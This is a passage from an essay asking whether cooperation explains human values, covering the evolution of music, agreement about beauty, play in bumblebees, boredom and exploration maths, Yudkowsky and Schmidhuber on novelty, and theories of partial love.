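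The difference matters for convergence. Agents who could inspect one another's commitments directly would not need to dance to prove them. Nick Bostrom has suggested that competition might eliminate displays such as art if agents found ways to advertise their qualities that used fewer resources.

### Cheesecake and red crests

The psychologist Steven Pinker compared music to cheesecake, which people like because they evolved to like fat and sugar, not because they evolved to like cheesecake itself. Music may similarly combine sounds that appeal to abilities we have for other reasons, such as understanding speech and picking out one sound among many. If speech evolved to help people cooperate, cooperation would help explain music only indirectly, by explaining one of the abilities that music appeals to.

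Mehr and colleagues reply that newborn babies can detect a beat, that parts of the brain respond specifically to music, that some people have a specific difficulty in perceiving it, and that people were making flutes at least 40,000 years ago. They don't claim that any one of these facts is decisive. The evidence from the brain is the easiest to doubt, because learning can also produce specialised brain regions. Literate adults have one for written words, and writing is far too recent for natural selection to have built it. Learning is less likely to explain what newborns can do.

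Darwin thought that music began as a way to charm the opposite sex. *The Evolution of Beauty* (2017), by the ornithologist Richard Prum, develops Darwin's wider idea that animals can choose mates for beauty alone, even when it is no guide to health. Suppose 50 male birds have red crests and 50 have blue ones, and each of 100 females mates once. If 60 females prefer red and 40 prefer blue, a red male mates 1.2 times on average and a blue male 0.8 times. Sons inherit their fathers' crests, but they also carry their mothers' preference and can pass it on to their daughters. Red crests and the preference for them therefore spread together, even though red males are no healthier than blue ones. Blue would have spread instead if 60 females had preferred blue at the start.

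If human taste developed like this, some of it would be an accident, and we would have little reason to expect it in other species. The account also doesn't depend on cooperation. A couple may cooperate in raising their young, but the crests spread because some suitors win mates over others.

Courtship does not explain all of music, though. *Music production and its role in coalition signaling during foraging contexts* points out that people also sing at work, in mourning and before battle, and that children sing long before they are looking for a mate. Comparisons with other animals also count against the courtship explanation. In seals, baleen whales and some songbirds, mainly males learn songs, as one would expect if the songs served to attract females. Savage and colleagues note that humans, parrots and elephants show no such bias.

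Music may well have more than one origin, and researchers still propose new ones. *Three evolutionary functions of human music* suggests that music evolved for defending against predators, obtaining food and preparing for war.

### Songs in 60 societies, and a people who didn't dance

In 2019, Mehr and other researchers published a study of singing in the same 60 societies that Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse had used. They tested whether ethnographers associated singing with 20 kinds of occasion or activity, using both the archive's subject labels and a search for related words. As Savage and colleagues report, both methods supported 14 of the links, including those with dance, infancy, healing, mourning and work. Only one method supported the other six, which included love, war and, as it happens, group bonding. (The archive's nearest label for group bonding covers social relationships in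 general, so this is not much of a setback for the theory.)

Savage and colleagues say that all 20 have to do with social bonding. But they define bonding broadly enough to include soothing a baby, wooing a lover and uniting a group by excluding outsiders. It is hard to think of an occasion for singing to other people that wouldn't qualify. They admit that this makes their theory hard to refute, though they list some results that would count against it, such as finding that singing in time makes a group look stronger without making its members feel closer.

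Manvir Singh and Kim Hill describe an exception in *Loss of dance and infant-directed song among the Northern Aché* (2025). The Northern Aché of Paraguay lived by hunting and gathering until the 1970s. Hill spent about ten years in total with them between 1977 and 2020 and never saw them dance or sing to babies. Parents calmed their babies with playful speech, smiles and funny faces. Adults did sing, but alone, men mostly about hunting and women mostly about dead relatives. Singh and Hill think earlier generations probably had dances and lullabies, and that the Northern Aché lost them when their numbers fell or when they moved to reservations.

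The Northern Aché may still have inherited the same musical abilities as everyone else, just as a child who never hears speech doesn't learn to talk but can still have the capacity for language. But if parents sang to babies by instinct, the custom should have survived. The loss of the custom is a bigger problem for Mehr and colleagues' account of lullabies than for Savage and colleagues' theory, which gives culture a large role from the start.

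The Aché are stronger evidence against convergence. They are well known among anthropologists for how widely they share food, but they don't dance or sing together, so people can cooperate closely without doing either. Some other species cooperate without any music. Savage and colleagues expect musical behaviour to evolve in other animals that form many close relationships, but they acknowledge that bees and ants hold large colonies together with the help of chemical signals from a queen.

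### Why some people enjoy music more than others

In *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues (2025) gave 9,169 Swedish twins a questionnaire about the pleasure they get from music. It covered strong emotions, changes of mood, finding new music, moving to music and feeling close to others through it. Scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between non-identical twins, who share about half as much of their genetic variation. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a rough estimate that genes account for 62 percent of the variation in scores. Their best model estimated 54 percent.

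About 70 percent of this genetic influence on how much people enjoy music was separate from the genetic influences on musical hearing and on how strongly people respond to rewards in general.

Musical hearing had a stronger genetic link with the social pleasures of music than with any of the other four kinds of musical pleasure, and Bignardi and colleagues suggest that this could fit the bonding theory. This is weak support, because twin studies explain why people differ, not why a species has a trait. For example, people have two lungs because of natural selection, but differences in how many lungs people have are usually due to surgery. The genetic influences on the five pleasures partly overlapped, which suggests that enjoying the company is one of several partly separate ways of enjoying music.

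The questionnaire also measured how much people enjoy music, whatever they listen to, so twins could get the same score even if one loved opera and the other heavy metal.

### How far people agree about beauty

Even a correct theory of how music and the sense of beauty evolved would leave open what people value in music or in a scenic view. In *Why evolution doesn’t explain value*, Lele (2011) grants for the sake of argument that evolution explains where our value judgements come from, but says that such explanations still "miss the point". He is asking about the basis of value, but which things people find beautiful is also a factual question. If cooperation determined the answer, we might expect people who cooperate to agree about what is beautiful.

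Researchers measure agreement by dividing taste into a shared part and a private part. Suppose Nora and Tom rate two landscapes and two paintings from 0 to 10.

| | Nora | Tom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First landscape | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Second landscape | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| First painting | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Second painting | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The ratings average 5 for both the landscapes and the paintings. Each landscape's average is 2 points from 5, and each person's rating is 1 point from the landscape's average. Variance, the usual measure of spread, squares these distances, so shared taste accounts for 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of the variation in the landscape ratings. For the paintings, the first distance is 1 point and the second is 2, so shared taste accounts for only 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent.

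Real studies use many more people and pictures, and correct for people who give high ratings to everything. They may also show each picture twice, because a rating that changes the second time could reflect a passing mood rather than a private taste. A simpler method is to correlate each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's.

In 2018, Edward Vessel and colleagues found that people's ratings of faces and natural landscapes agreed much more than their ratings of buildings or artworks. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* likewise describes more agreement about natural scenes than about abstract images. Culture also affects taste. In *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art*, Chinese and Western viewers responded differently to the kinds of perspective in traditional paintings, although both groups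 preferred landscapes to pictures of people.

This pattern doesn't fit well with the view that the sense of beauty exists to unite people, because people agree least about the things they make for one another. The usual explanations for why people agree about nature don't involve cooperation. *Experiencing beauty in everyday life* mentions the theory that symmetrical faces attract us because symmetry may be a sign of good genes, and other researchers think people like landscapes where their ancestors could have lived well. Both explanations could apply to solitary animals, since they also have to choose mates and places to live.

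A defender of the bonding theory could answer that taste in art unites smaller groups, and that disagreement between groups helps each recognise its own members. Teenagers' taste in bands often works like this. But people with a lot in common can also differ in taste. *Aesthetic experience models human learning* gives an example from research on visual art, where some people respond best to works that inspire awe and others to works that frighten them. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* used recordings of 22 classical singers performing lullabies, pop songs and opera arias, and found that listeners differed widely over which voices they liked. Voices are natural and singing is the oldest kind of music, so modern art can't explain all the disagreement.

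### Listening alone

People also enjoy music alone. Savage and colleagues reply that solitary listening can remind people of friends who once heard the same music with them. It can also help them make friends later, since young adults who meet online talk about music more than about other topics. Some uses of music, such as staying awake while driving, are not social, but Savage and colleagues never claimed that bonding was the only use. They add that the brain connections that make music rewarding in a group also let people enjoy it alone.

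This last reply is the best one, and it is enough to defend a theory of origin. A taste for music that evolved for singing with others could also lead people to enjoy music alone on headphones, just as the taste for sugar leads them to enjoy calorie-free sweeteners.

But people who listen to music alone aren't looking to bond. Suppose a nurse drives home after a night shift, listening to string quartets that none of her friends can stand. If she wanted company, a phone-in programme would suit her better. She may enjoy expecting one note and hearing another, and Savage and colleagues themselves trace much of the pleasure of music to predictions of this kind. A hermit could enjoy that too. He could also enjoy discovering a new pattern, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber thinks is what makes music interesting.

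People do listen to music for social reasons. *Dimensions of music use motivations*, another twin study, includes these among several motives for using music, along with expressing one's identity. A theory of bonding describes the content of the social reasons well but is less informative about the others.

### Beauty that nobody sees

Cooperation explains the sense of natural beauty even less well. People don't make sunsets, so a sunset isn't evidence of anyone's commitment, and watching one takes no coordination. Two friends may feel closer after watching a sunset together, but they probably wouldn't have gone if neither had thought it worth seeing. The theory that people evolved to like places that were good to live in could explain why they like lakes and green valleys, but not why they like deserts or the stars.

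In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asked whether beauty would matter even if no one ever experienced it. He imagined one world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers and sunsets, and another that was a heap of filth. No one had ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the filthy one.

One objection is that we can't consider the two worlds without picturing them. We enjoy imagining one and recoil from the other, so our preference may be for the experience and not for the unseen world. Henry Sidgwick, whom Moore was answering, thought beauty had no value apart from some mind that could appreciate it. Moore thought unseen beauty had only a tiny value compared with the enjoyment of beauty, and in his later book *Ethics* (1912) he concluded that nothing could be good in itself unless it included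 some kind of consciousness.

The objection doesn't support explaining the sense of beauty by cooperation, though it seems strong. People can care about a place where there is nobody to cooperate with if Moore's 1903 view was right, and even if Sidgwick was right that beauty matters because someone enjoys it, one person is enough.

### Why this song?

If the bonding theory is correct, it explains why music exists, why so much of it has a steady beat and repeated phrases, and even part of people's taste in music. Savage and colleagues cite experiments in which five-month-old babies preferred to look at a person who sang a tune they had heard from a parent, and fourteen-month-olds were more helpful to a stranger who sang a familiar song. Preschool children also use familiar songs to choose friends. A song can help identify members of a group, because someone who knows it has probably spent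 time with others who sing it.

But almost any distinctive, memorable tune can serve as a password, just as Köster and colleagues could have forbidden any harmless berry and given their agents the same practice. The need for a shared song explains why a village teaches its children the local song, but not why that song has its particular melody.

Cooperation explains even less about the differences between people who grew up with the same songs. Two sisters may have sung in the same church choir since they were seven and made most of their friends there. One plays Bach at home every evening, while the other has never liked him but still turns up to rehearsals.

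## Are play, curiosity and boredom anything more than efficient learning?

Music may at least have helped our ancestors cooperate. It is harder to see how cooperation explains why a girl would spend an afternoon alone on a beach, piling up stones and knocking them down. She may be learning how stones balance, and learning is the usual explanation for play and curiosity. Even Millidge, who attributes many human values to cooperation, traces play and curiosity to a drive to explore. If he is right, cooperation has little to do with them, though people may still want something from them besides what they learn.

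### Bees that roll balls

Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022), in *Do bumble bees play?*, put wooden balls between a bumblebee nest and a feeding area. A clear path led to the food, with nine loose balls on one side and nine fixed balls on the other. Over 18 days, for three hours a day, 45 bees rolled balls 910 times, one of them 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees visited both sides about equally often. Afterwards they averaged 33 visits to the loose balls and 21 to the fixed ones.

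In another experiment, 42 bees walked to their food through a chamber that was sometimes blue and sometimes yellow, and only one of the colours came with balls. When the bees later had to choose between two empty chambers, they tended to prefer the colour they associated with balls, which suggests that they found rolling the balls rewarding. The evidence is statistically significant but not overwhelming, and the bees also generally liked yellow.

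The bees don't seem to have been doing anything useful. They had plenty of food and never tried to feed from the balls. They rolled them in all directions, including towards the path, so they were probably not tidying up. Males rolled balls 330 times without trying to mate with one, and all 16 mating attempts the researchers saw were with female bees.

Rolling balls might still be good practice. Bees did it most when they were three to seven days old, and parts of a bumblebee's brain are most adaptable in its first week. Young bees also have to learn how to get nectar out of flowers. But the bees didn't get faster at rolling, and the experiments didn't test whether it made them better at handling flowers. Galpayage Dona and colleagues don't settle what the behavior is for, and they can't rule out that the bees played because they had little else to do in the laboratory.

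Bumblebees cooperate closely, so one might suspect that cooperation has something to do with their play. But each bee rolled its ball by itself. The males, which collect no food for the colony, rolled each ball for 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds for the females. Animals that live mostly alone are better evidence. In 1999, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported that two of the eight octopuses they studied repeatedly squirted water at a floating bottle. Scientists have also observed play in some fish, frogs and lizards, as Quaglia (2022) notes in *Do bees play?*

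Cooperation matters more when animals play together. Two puppies can keep play-fighting only if neither bites too hard. Even play with objects may be partly social. *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications*, a study of wild ravens, notes that one raven's play can set off play in others. But the need to keep a playmate explains only why a puppy holds back, not why it wanted to wrestle.

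### Alone with a button

In a 2014 study by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues, 55 students each received a mild electric shock, and 42 said they would pay to avoid another. All 55 then spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think and, if they wished, press a button that gave the same shock. Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) report in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* that 25 of the students pressed it, including 71 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women. Most of them pressed it once or twice, but one person pressed it 119 times and another 190 times.

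Wilson and his colleagues concluded that many people find being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that even a shock is a welcome distraction. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014), in *Is thinking really aversive?*, found little support for this in the data. On average, students in the other experiments had rated thinking as "somewhat enjoyable". The shock was also very mild. Even the 42 students who said they would pay to avoid it rated it 4.12 on a pleasantness scale where 5 was neutral. Only 18 of them shocked themselves. Of those, 14 said they had been curious about the shock or its effects, and four mentioned boredom.

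In *Would you fund this movie?*, Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised that people didn't enjoy it much. That is some evidence that they weren't looking for a gloomy result, but it doesn't explain why so many students mentioned curiosity.

Eder and colleagues tested the explanations against each other in four experiments with 254 people. They first adjusted the shock for each person so that it was slightly painful. In the first experiment, 70 people could press four buttons, which gave a weaker shock, the familiar one, a stronger one, or one of random strength. Of the 70, 62 shocked themselves at least once, and most tried all four buttons, although someone who only wanted a distraction could have kept to the weakest. In a later experiment, people still pressed the buttons when they were given help with thinking pleasant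 thoughts.

So curiosity probably explains more of the behaviour than a dislike of thinking does. Boredom seems to matter too, since people who found the waiting period more boring gave themselves more shocks. Either way, they were alone, so pressing the button could not gain them anything from anyone else. They also learned little that they could use later, and the person who took 190 shocks was probably no longer learning anything by the last one.

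### What boredom might be for

An animal looking for food has to divide its time between exploiting the best option it has found so far and exploring options of unknown worth. Geana and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, suggest that boredom helps balance the two by making people uncomfortable when they have stopped learning. In three experiments, they varied how much useful information people could get from a task. People felt more bored when there was little to learn, and those who were more bored explored more. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* similarly found that people avoided the more monotonous of two options.

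Boredom may also signal an opportunity cost, the value of what a person gives up by continuing their current activity. *In search of boredom*, by Danckert and Elpidorou, describes an experiment in which people had to sit and think, either in an empty room or in one with things to do, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle, that they were not allowed to touch. People were more bored in the room with the Lego, although both groups had the same task. Agrawal and colleagues (2022) combine the two ideas, proposing that boredom reflects the value of the exploring a person is missing, and mental fatigue reflects the value of pausing to work through what they already know.

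Danckert and Elpidorou think neither idea is enough by itself. A speech in a language one doesn't understand can be new and still boring, while a regular family meal can be enjoyable without being new. They suggest that boredom arises when people are less mentally engaged than they want to be. The learning account can explain the speech, because a listener who can't follow it can't learn much from it. The family meal is harder to explain, because people go for the company and the food and don't mind if they learn nothing.

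Artificial learners can also benefit from something like boredom. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2019), in *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, compare their program to a child throwing a ball for a dog. The dog enjoys throws it is still learning to predict, and once it can catch them all, the child has to invent a new one to keep it interested. They argue that a program that only looked for informative results would keep returning to the same few. In their simulations, agents that lost interest in what they had already learned built better models of their surroundings than other curious agents did.

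The dog in the comparison stands for a part of the agent's own program, so the agent needs no partner. A castaway who found a fairly good fishing spot would face the same problem in deciding whether to look for a better one.

### How much exploring is worthwhile?

In a simplified version of the castaway's problem, an agent has *T* turns and a very large number of options. Each option has a fixed value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent learns an option's value by trying it. It tries *n* different options, then repeats the best one until its turns run out.

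The agent earns 0.5 a turn on average while it is trying things. The best of *n* options is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The agent repeats this option for *T* − *n* turns, so its expected total is

0.5*n* + (*T* − *n*)*n*/(*n* + 1).

If we write *m* for *n* + 1, this becomes

*T* + 1.5 − *m*/2 − (*T* + 1)/*m*.

The last two terms are the losses from exploring too much and too little. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when *m* is √(2(*T* + 1)). So the agent should try about √(2(*T* + 1)) − 1 options.

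| Turns available | Options to try | Turns spent repeating the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 (60%) |
| 100 | 13 | 87 (87%) |
| 1,000 | 44 | 956 (96%) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 998,587 (99.9%) |

An agent with more time should try more options, but spend a smaller share of its life trying them. An agent that could stop as soon as it found a good enough option would usually explore even less. With 1,000 turns, it should settle for the first option worth about 0.97 or more, which takes a little over 30 tries to find on average.

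Cooperation changes how much each agent should explore. If ten agents with 1,000 turns each share their discoveries, and all of them can use the best option at once, each should try 14 options instead of the 44 a lone agent should try. Together they try 140, so the group learns more than a lone agent would, while each member needs less curiosity. Cooperation could therefore explain why a society would pay a few explorers, but a hermit needs to explore more than any member of that society does.

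### Yudkowsky's praise of boredom

Any intelligent agent has to explore, but Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that it would not necessarily get bored. He accepts that human boredom probably evolved because it made our ancestors explore. But he thinks people now want a steady supply of new things for its own sake, and that an agent could explore efficiently without wanting this.

For example, if the options facing the agent with 1,000 turns were songs, it would listen to 44 of them and then play the best one 956 times in a row. Its calculations include no penalty for repetition. Yudkowsky expects a machine that wanted only paperclips to behave similarly. It would put a lot of effort into finding better methods at first, less as the improvements became smaller, and then use the best method over and over.

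He doesn't think people want everything to be new, and he thinks nobody should want to get bored with breathing or with changing their mind when the evidence changes. He imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game because each position is different. Then it learns to watch its own program at work and sees the same few steps every time. He thinks the novelty that matters lies somewhere between the individual positions and the program's steps, in activities that still have something to teach us, so changing the colours in a video game doesn't make it a new game.

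If he is right, evolved aliens might not share our kind of boredom. They might play the best level of their best video game forever, and leave the search for a better one to machines that feel nothing. Or they might get bored too easily to get good at any game.

We can test whether people want novelty only to find good things by imagining that they no longer have to search. Suppose a completely reliable critic tells a man which film, of all those ever made, he will enjoy most. If he watched new films only to find the best one, he could now watch this one every evening. Most people would still want to see a different film the next day.

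The film wouldn't be as good the second time, whereas the options in the example have a fixed worth. The example leaves this difference out because an agent need not tire of things as we do. The paperclip machine values its millionth paperclip as much as its first. Learning also explains only part of why people tire of things. Suppose a woman gives tomato soup 10 points, or 6 if she also had it the day before, and scores leek soup the same way. She does best by alternating between them, even though she has nothing left to learn about either.

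### Changing worlds and instrumental boredom

A more serious objection is that the real world keeps changing, so an agent may never finish exploring. Suppose the value of every option changes every 1,000 turns. The agent would then explore for 44 turns, repeat its favourite for 956, and start again. If the values changed every ten turns, it would explore for four of them, and we might easily mistake it for an agent that values novelty for its own sake.

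So the objection is right that efficient exploration may go on forever, but the agent would explore only as much as changes in its world made worthwhile. If its world stopped changing, it would stop exploring and miss nothing. Many people would be sorry to hear that nothing was left to discover, even if they were told that everything they already had would stay just as good.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that boredom is useful as a means to the goals of any agent with a lot left to explore, and that human boredom is partly such a means. People tire quickly of some things and hardly at all of others, such as food and sex, so evolution can't have given us one rate of boredom for everything. The commenter adds that the paperclip machine looks so dull only because it has nothing left to discover.

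This explains much everyday boredom well. A clerk bored with a filing system may really want a faster one, which he would happily use for the next twenty years. The table also supports the point about unexplored worlds, because an agent with only ten turns does well to spend four of them exploring. But in a later talk, Yudkowsky answered that an ideal agent's solution to the exploration problem would still lead to a future we would find worthless. His answer is plausible for a stable world, where the agent would soon start repeating itself. In a world that kept changing, the agent might lead a varied life, though it would not object to a monotonous one.

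### Do people want that much novelty?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that Yudkowsky has described human boredom at all. He points out that many people seem happy to keep succeeding in the same way year after year, as long as they get money, status and sex. He thinks that when they do want something new, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status rather than to learn from it.

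Another commenter replied that such lives look repetitive only from a distance. A man may do the same job for thirty years but watch different films when he goes to the cinema. Even people who play one racing game thousands of times are often playing against friends, who drive differently each time.

Hanson is probably right about how much novelty people want. In Schwartz and Bardi's surveys, the value that covers excitement and novelty ranked eighth out of ten among the general population, well behind security. Some people are also content with a good deal of repetition, and a woman who has bowled every Thursday since 1985 can still enjoy it.

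His explanation by status is less convincing. Status can explain why people show off new things, such as the new car that the neighbours can see, but many of the new things people enjoy are cheap and private. It doesn't explain why someone would borrow a different detective novel from the library every week and never mention it to anyone.

### Beauty as progress

Schmidhuber has proposed a more ambitious theory, in which the same kind of learning explains curiosity, art, science and jokes. He starts from compression, which means storing information in a shorter form by using its patterns. For example, a row of 1,000 digits that alternates between 0 and 1 can be shortened to "write 01 five hundred times".

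According to Schmidhuber, something seems beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly with what they already know. It is interesting while they are still finding shorter descriptions. If a description takes *L*₁ units of information before the observer learns something and *L*₂ afterwards, the reward is

*L*₁ − *L*₂.

Suppose a listener needs 1,000 units of memory to store a new melody. She then notices that the second half repeats the first with a different ending, so she needs only 600 and saves 400. The next time she hears it, she may save only 10 more. On this theory, random noise is dull because it has no pattern to find, and a single endless note is dull because everybody finds its pattern at once. A joke works because the punchline suddenly makes sense of details that had seemed unconnected.

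This describes the pleasure of solving a puzzle well, and perhaps much of the pleasure in science. It explains less well why people go back to things they know. Someone may have learned every note of a song by fifteen and still want to hear it at fifty. Schmidhuber can say that the song remains beautiful because it is easy to compress, but a single endless note is even easier to compress, and people don't want to keep hearing it.

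Yudkowsky offers a different kind of counterexample. A machine encrypts a long row of zeros so that they look random, and shows the result to an agent, which can't compress it. The machine then reveals the key, and the agent discovers that the data was all zeros. A million units of information might shrink to a thousand, a gain of 999,000. The machine can repeat this indefinitely with new keys. An agent that cared only about progress in compression would prefer this to every symphony and every scientific discovery, because none of them offers such large gains so quickly.

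A defender of Schmidhuber could reply that people can't decode a million digits in their heads, so the machine would give us no progress, and music and science may be our best sources of it. This reply may save the theory as an account of how human pleasure in patterns works, but it doesn't show that progress is all we want from music or science. If surgery let us enjoy the machine's output, few of us would give up music for it. People who love crosswords already have a harmless version of the machine, and they don't usually want to do crosswords instead of everything else.

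### Investigating without curiosity

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who often writes with Yudkowsky, similarly argues that a capable agent can investigate whatever is worth investigating without feeling curious, because it can work out how useful the answer would be.

An agent can work out when to explore without feeling curious. Suppose it has an option worth 0.6 per turn and ten turns left, and could try an unknown option whose worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The unknown option is worth 0.5 on average, so trying it once gives up an average of 0.1. But it has a 40 percent chance of being better than 0.6, by an average of 0.2. That makes an expected gain of 0.08 on each of the nine remaining turns, or 0.72 in total, so the agent should try it. With only two turns left, the expected gain would be 0.08 and the expected loss still 0.1, so the agent should stay with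 the option it has.

Such calculations are rarely this easy. A child can't work out what she will gain from taking a clock apart, since she doesn't know what she will find inside. Agents with limited time and computing power may need a drive to explore unfamiliar things as a rough substitute for calculation, and Yu and colleagues' simulations suggest that such a drive can work well. Geana and colleagues suggest that seeking information may have become rewarding in itself because it is so basic to learning. Soares's argument therefore shows that a good investigator needn't be curious, but it doesn't show that curiosity would be rare among other minds.

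Even if a drive to learn were common among other minds, it might not lead them to care about the things that interest us. Two investigators could have equally strong drives to learn, and one might spend its life on prime numbers and the other on gossip. Human curiosity also persists when the answer isn't worth the effort of finding it. A woman with a plane to catch at seven in the morning may stay up until three to find out who committed the murder in a novel, even though she will never need to know.

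## Why do people love one particular person rather than anyone with the same qualities?

People can follow their curiosity alone, but those who love each other usually share money, housework and the care of children. Cooperation is therefore a more plausible explanation for love than for play or a taste for string quartets. It is harder to explain partiality, which means caring more about particular people than about others with the same relevant qualities.

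### Sisters, cousins and twins

Biologists explain the love of relatives by kin selection. A gene that makes people help their relatives can spread even if the helpers have fewer children as a result, because the relatives may carry the same gene. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that such a gene tends to spread when

*rb* > *c*.

Here *c* is what the helper loses and *b* is what the relative gains, both measured in surviving children. Relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that the relative has inherited the same copy of the gene. It is 1/2 for full sisters and 1/8 for first cousins.

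Suppose a woman who gives away food in a famine has 0.3 fewer surviving children on average, and whoever gets the food has 0.8 more. If she gives it to her sister, *rb* is 0.4, which is more than 0.3, so selection favours giving. For a cousin, *rb* is only 0.1, so selection favours keeping the food.

Curry counts helping relatives as a kind of cooperation, although it need not leave both sides better off. For example, a woman who feeds her sister can end up with fewer children than if she had kept the food.

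Kin selection explains why people care about relatives more than strangers, but it doesn't fully explain which relatives they love most. A woman with an identical twin is as closely related to her twin's daughter as to her own, but we would expect her to love her own daughter more. The usual explanation is that people can't perceive genes, so they rely on cues such as having given birth to a child or brought her up. This also helps explain why adoptive parents love their children. But a mother who learned that the hospital had given her the wrong baby six years ago would not usually want to exchange him for the child who carries her genes.

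### Love as a lease

Spouses and friends are rarely close relatives, so love between them needs another explanation. The economist Robert Frank proposed one in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He compared looking for a partner to renting a flat, as Gelbart, Walter and colleagues (2025) explain in *The function of love*. A landlord would like to evict a tenant as soon as someone offers more, and a tenant would like to leave as soon as something cheaper comes up. If both were free to do so, neither could rely on the arrangement. A lease prevents this by making it expensive for either to back out.

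Frank thought love does the same for couples. A woman who married a man only because he was the best available would leave when a film star moved in next door. If she loves him, there is at least "a reasonable chance she would remain".

Love for one particular person can make a relationship worth starting. Suppose that each partner loses 10 points in money and opportunities by moving in together, and gains 2 points for each year they live together. If there is a one in four chance each year that one of them will leave for somebody better, the relationship lasts four years on average and each of them gains 8 points, so moving in isn't worthwhile. If love reduces that chance to one in ten, the relationship lasts ten years on average and each gains 20 points, which is more than they lose by moving in.

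### Being hard to replace

*Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) starts from the complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. Someone in desperate need is a bad risk because they may never be able to repay. Our ancestors would have had the same problem when they fell ill or broke a leg. If their friends had helped only people likely to repay, our ancestors would have lost those friends just when they most needed them.

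Tooby and Cosmides think the solution was to become irreplaceable. Suppose a man has a friend who brings him meat worth 5 points a month, though his neighbours would supply 4.5 points' worth if she died. Another friend gives him medical help worth only 3 points a month, but nobody else nearby can provide it. Over a year, he would lose 6 points without the hunter and 36 without the healer. If he must give up 10 points to nurse either of them through an illness, he is better off nursing the healer and abandoning the hunter, although the hunter gives him more.

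If this problem shaped human psychology, people should want others to value them as individuals, look for groups where their talents are rare, and resent newcomers with the same talents. Tooby and Cosmides reported seeing all three in everyday life, but they knew of no experiments on these traits specifically.

They also describe how a strong friendship could grow from a slight preference. If a woman would go to great lengths to save her neighbour's life, the neighbour has a reason to keep her alive too. This makes the neighbour more valuable to her, which gives her more reason to protect the neighbour, and so on. They suggest that even an arbitrary decision, such as an oath of friendship, might start the process.

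Tooby and Cosmides point out that people take a friend's insistence on immediate repayment as a sign that the friendship is weak. They think people evolved to enjoy helping their friends without looking for a return, so friendship on this account is not a disguised exchange of favours. This is the best case for explaining love by cooperation, because it explains why people would care about particular friends for their own sake and not just help them out of habit.

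### Do people in love ignore the alternatives?

Some experiments support Frank. *Manipulation of Self-Expansion Alters Responses to Attractive Alternative Partners* describes a 2008 study by Maner, Rouby and Gonzaga in which people wrote about a time when they felt either strong love for their partner or extreme happiness. Those who wrote about love then paid less attention to photographs of attractive strangers.

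Kowal, Bode and colleagues (2024), in *Love as a Commitment Device*, asked 86,310 people in 90 countries how likely they would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to marry someone who had every quality they desired but whom they didn't love. Most were reluctant. Kowal and colleagues had predicted that people with the most to lose from a separation would insist on love most, and women, people with poorer financial prospects and people with more children did insist on it more.

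However, the difference between women and men was only about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), and the effects of money and children were much smaller. People in less developed countries also cared less about love, although one might expect them to have more to lose. Kowal and colleagues suggest that films and popular culture in richer countries encourage people to value romance.

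Gelbart and colleagues found more direct evidence against Frank. They asked 191 couples to rate themselves, their partners and their ideal partners on 20 traits, such as kindness. They then calculated how many other participants would suit each person less well than their partner did. People with better alternatives loved their partners less, but if love protects couples from temptation, it should be at least as strong in these people. In another study, which followed 166 couples for a year, love tended to decline when the alternatives improved relative to the partner. They found the same link between love and alternatives in all 44 countries they studied.

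They propose instead that love keeps couples together by discouraging rivals. In an experiment with 253 single people, some rated how strongly each of 23 actions, such as writing someone a song, showed love. Others rated how their interest in pursuing a person would change if that person did these things for somebody else. The more love an action showed, the more it put people off, with a correlation of −0.91. This fits the proposal, but most theories of love would also predict that people lose interest in someone who is obviously in love with another person.

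The results are less damaging to Frank than they may look. Most of the couples had been together for many years, and Gelbart and colleagues accept that love might suppress interest in alternatives early in a relationship. The link was also modest, and in the first study the quality of the alternatives accounted for only about 7 percent of the differences in how much people loved their partners. A woman may love her husband a little less when better partners are available and still not regard him as replaceable.

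### A perfect duplicate

Suppose Maya learns that the man who came home last night is a perfect copy of her husband, Daniel, with the same face, the same jokes and what seem to be the same memories. She would have no reason to mind if somebody had secretly replaced her kettle with an identical one, but she would want to know what had happened to Daniel. She might come to love the copy too, and still grieve for her husband.

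If Maya loved only Daniel's qualities, a copy of him would do just as well, and a slightly funnier and more helpful man would do better. Most people who love someone don't think like this. Daniel's qualities still matter, since she may have fallen in love with him because he made her laugh, and she might stop loving him if he became cruel. But the qualities that attracted her to Daniel don't fully describe what she loves now.

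One could defend the list of Daniel's qualities by adding "has been married to Maya for twelve years", which is true of neither the copy nor the funnier man. But it couldn't be true of anyone else either, and it matters to Maya only because she is the one who married him.

### What do lovers value?

In *The Examined Life* (1989), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people in love want to form a "we" with one particular person. They tie their well-being together and make important decisions jointly, until each regards the couple as part of who they are. Anyone who then looked for a better partner would have to be willing to destroy part of themselves. Maya has formed a "we" with Daniel, not with his copy.

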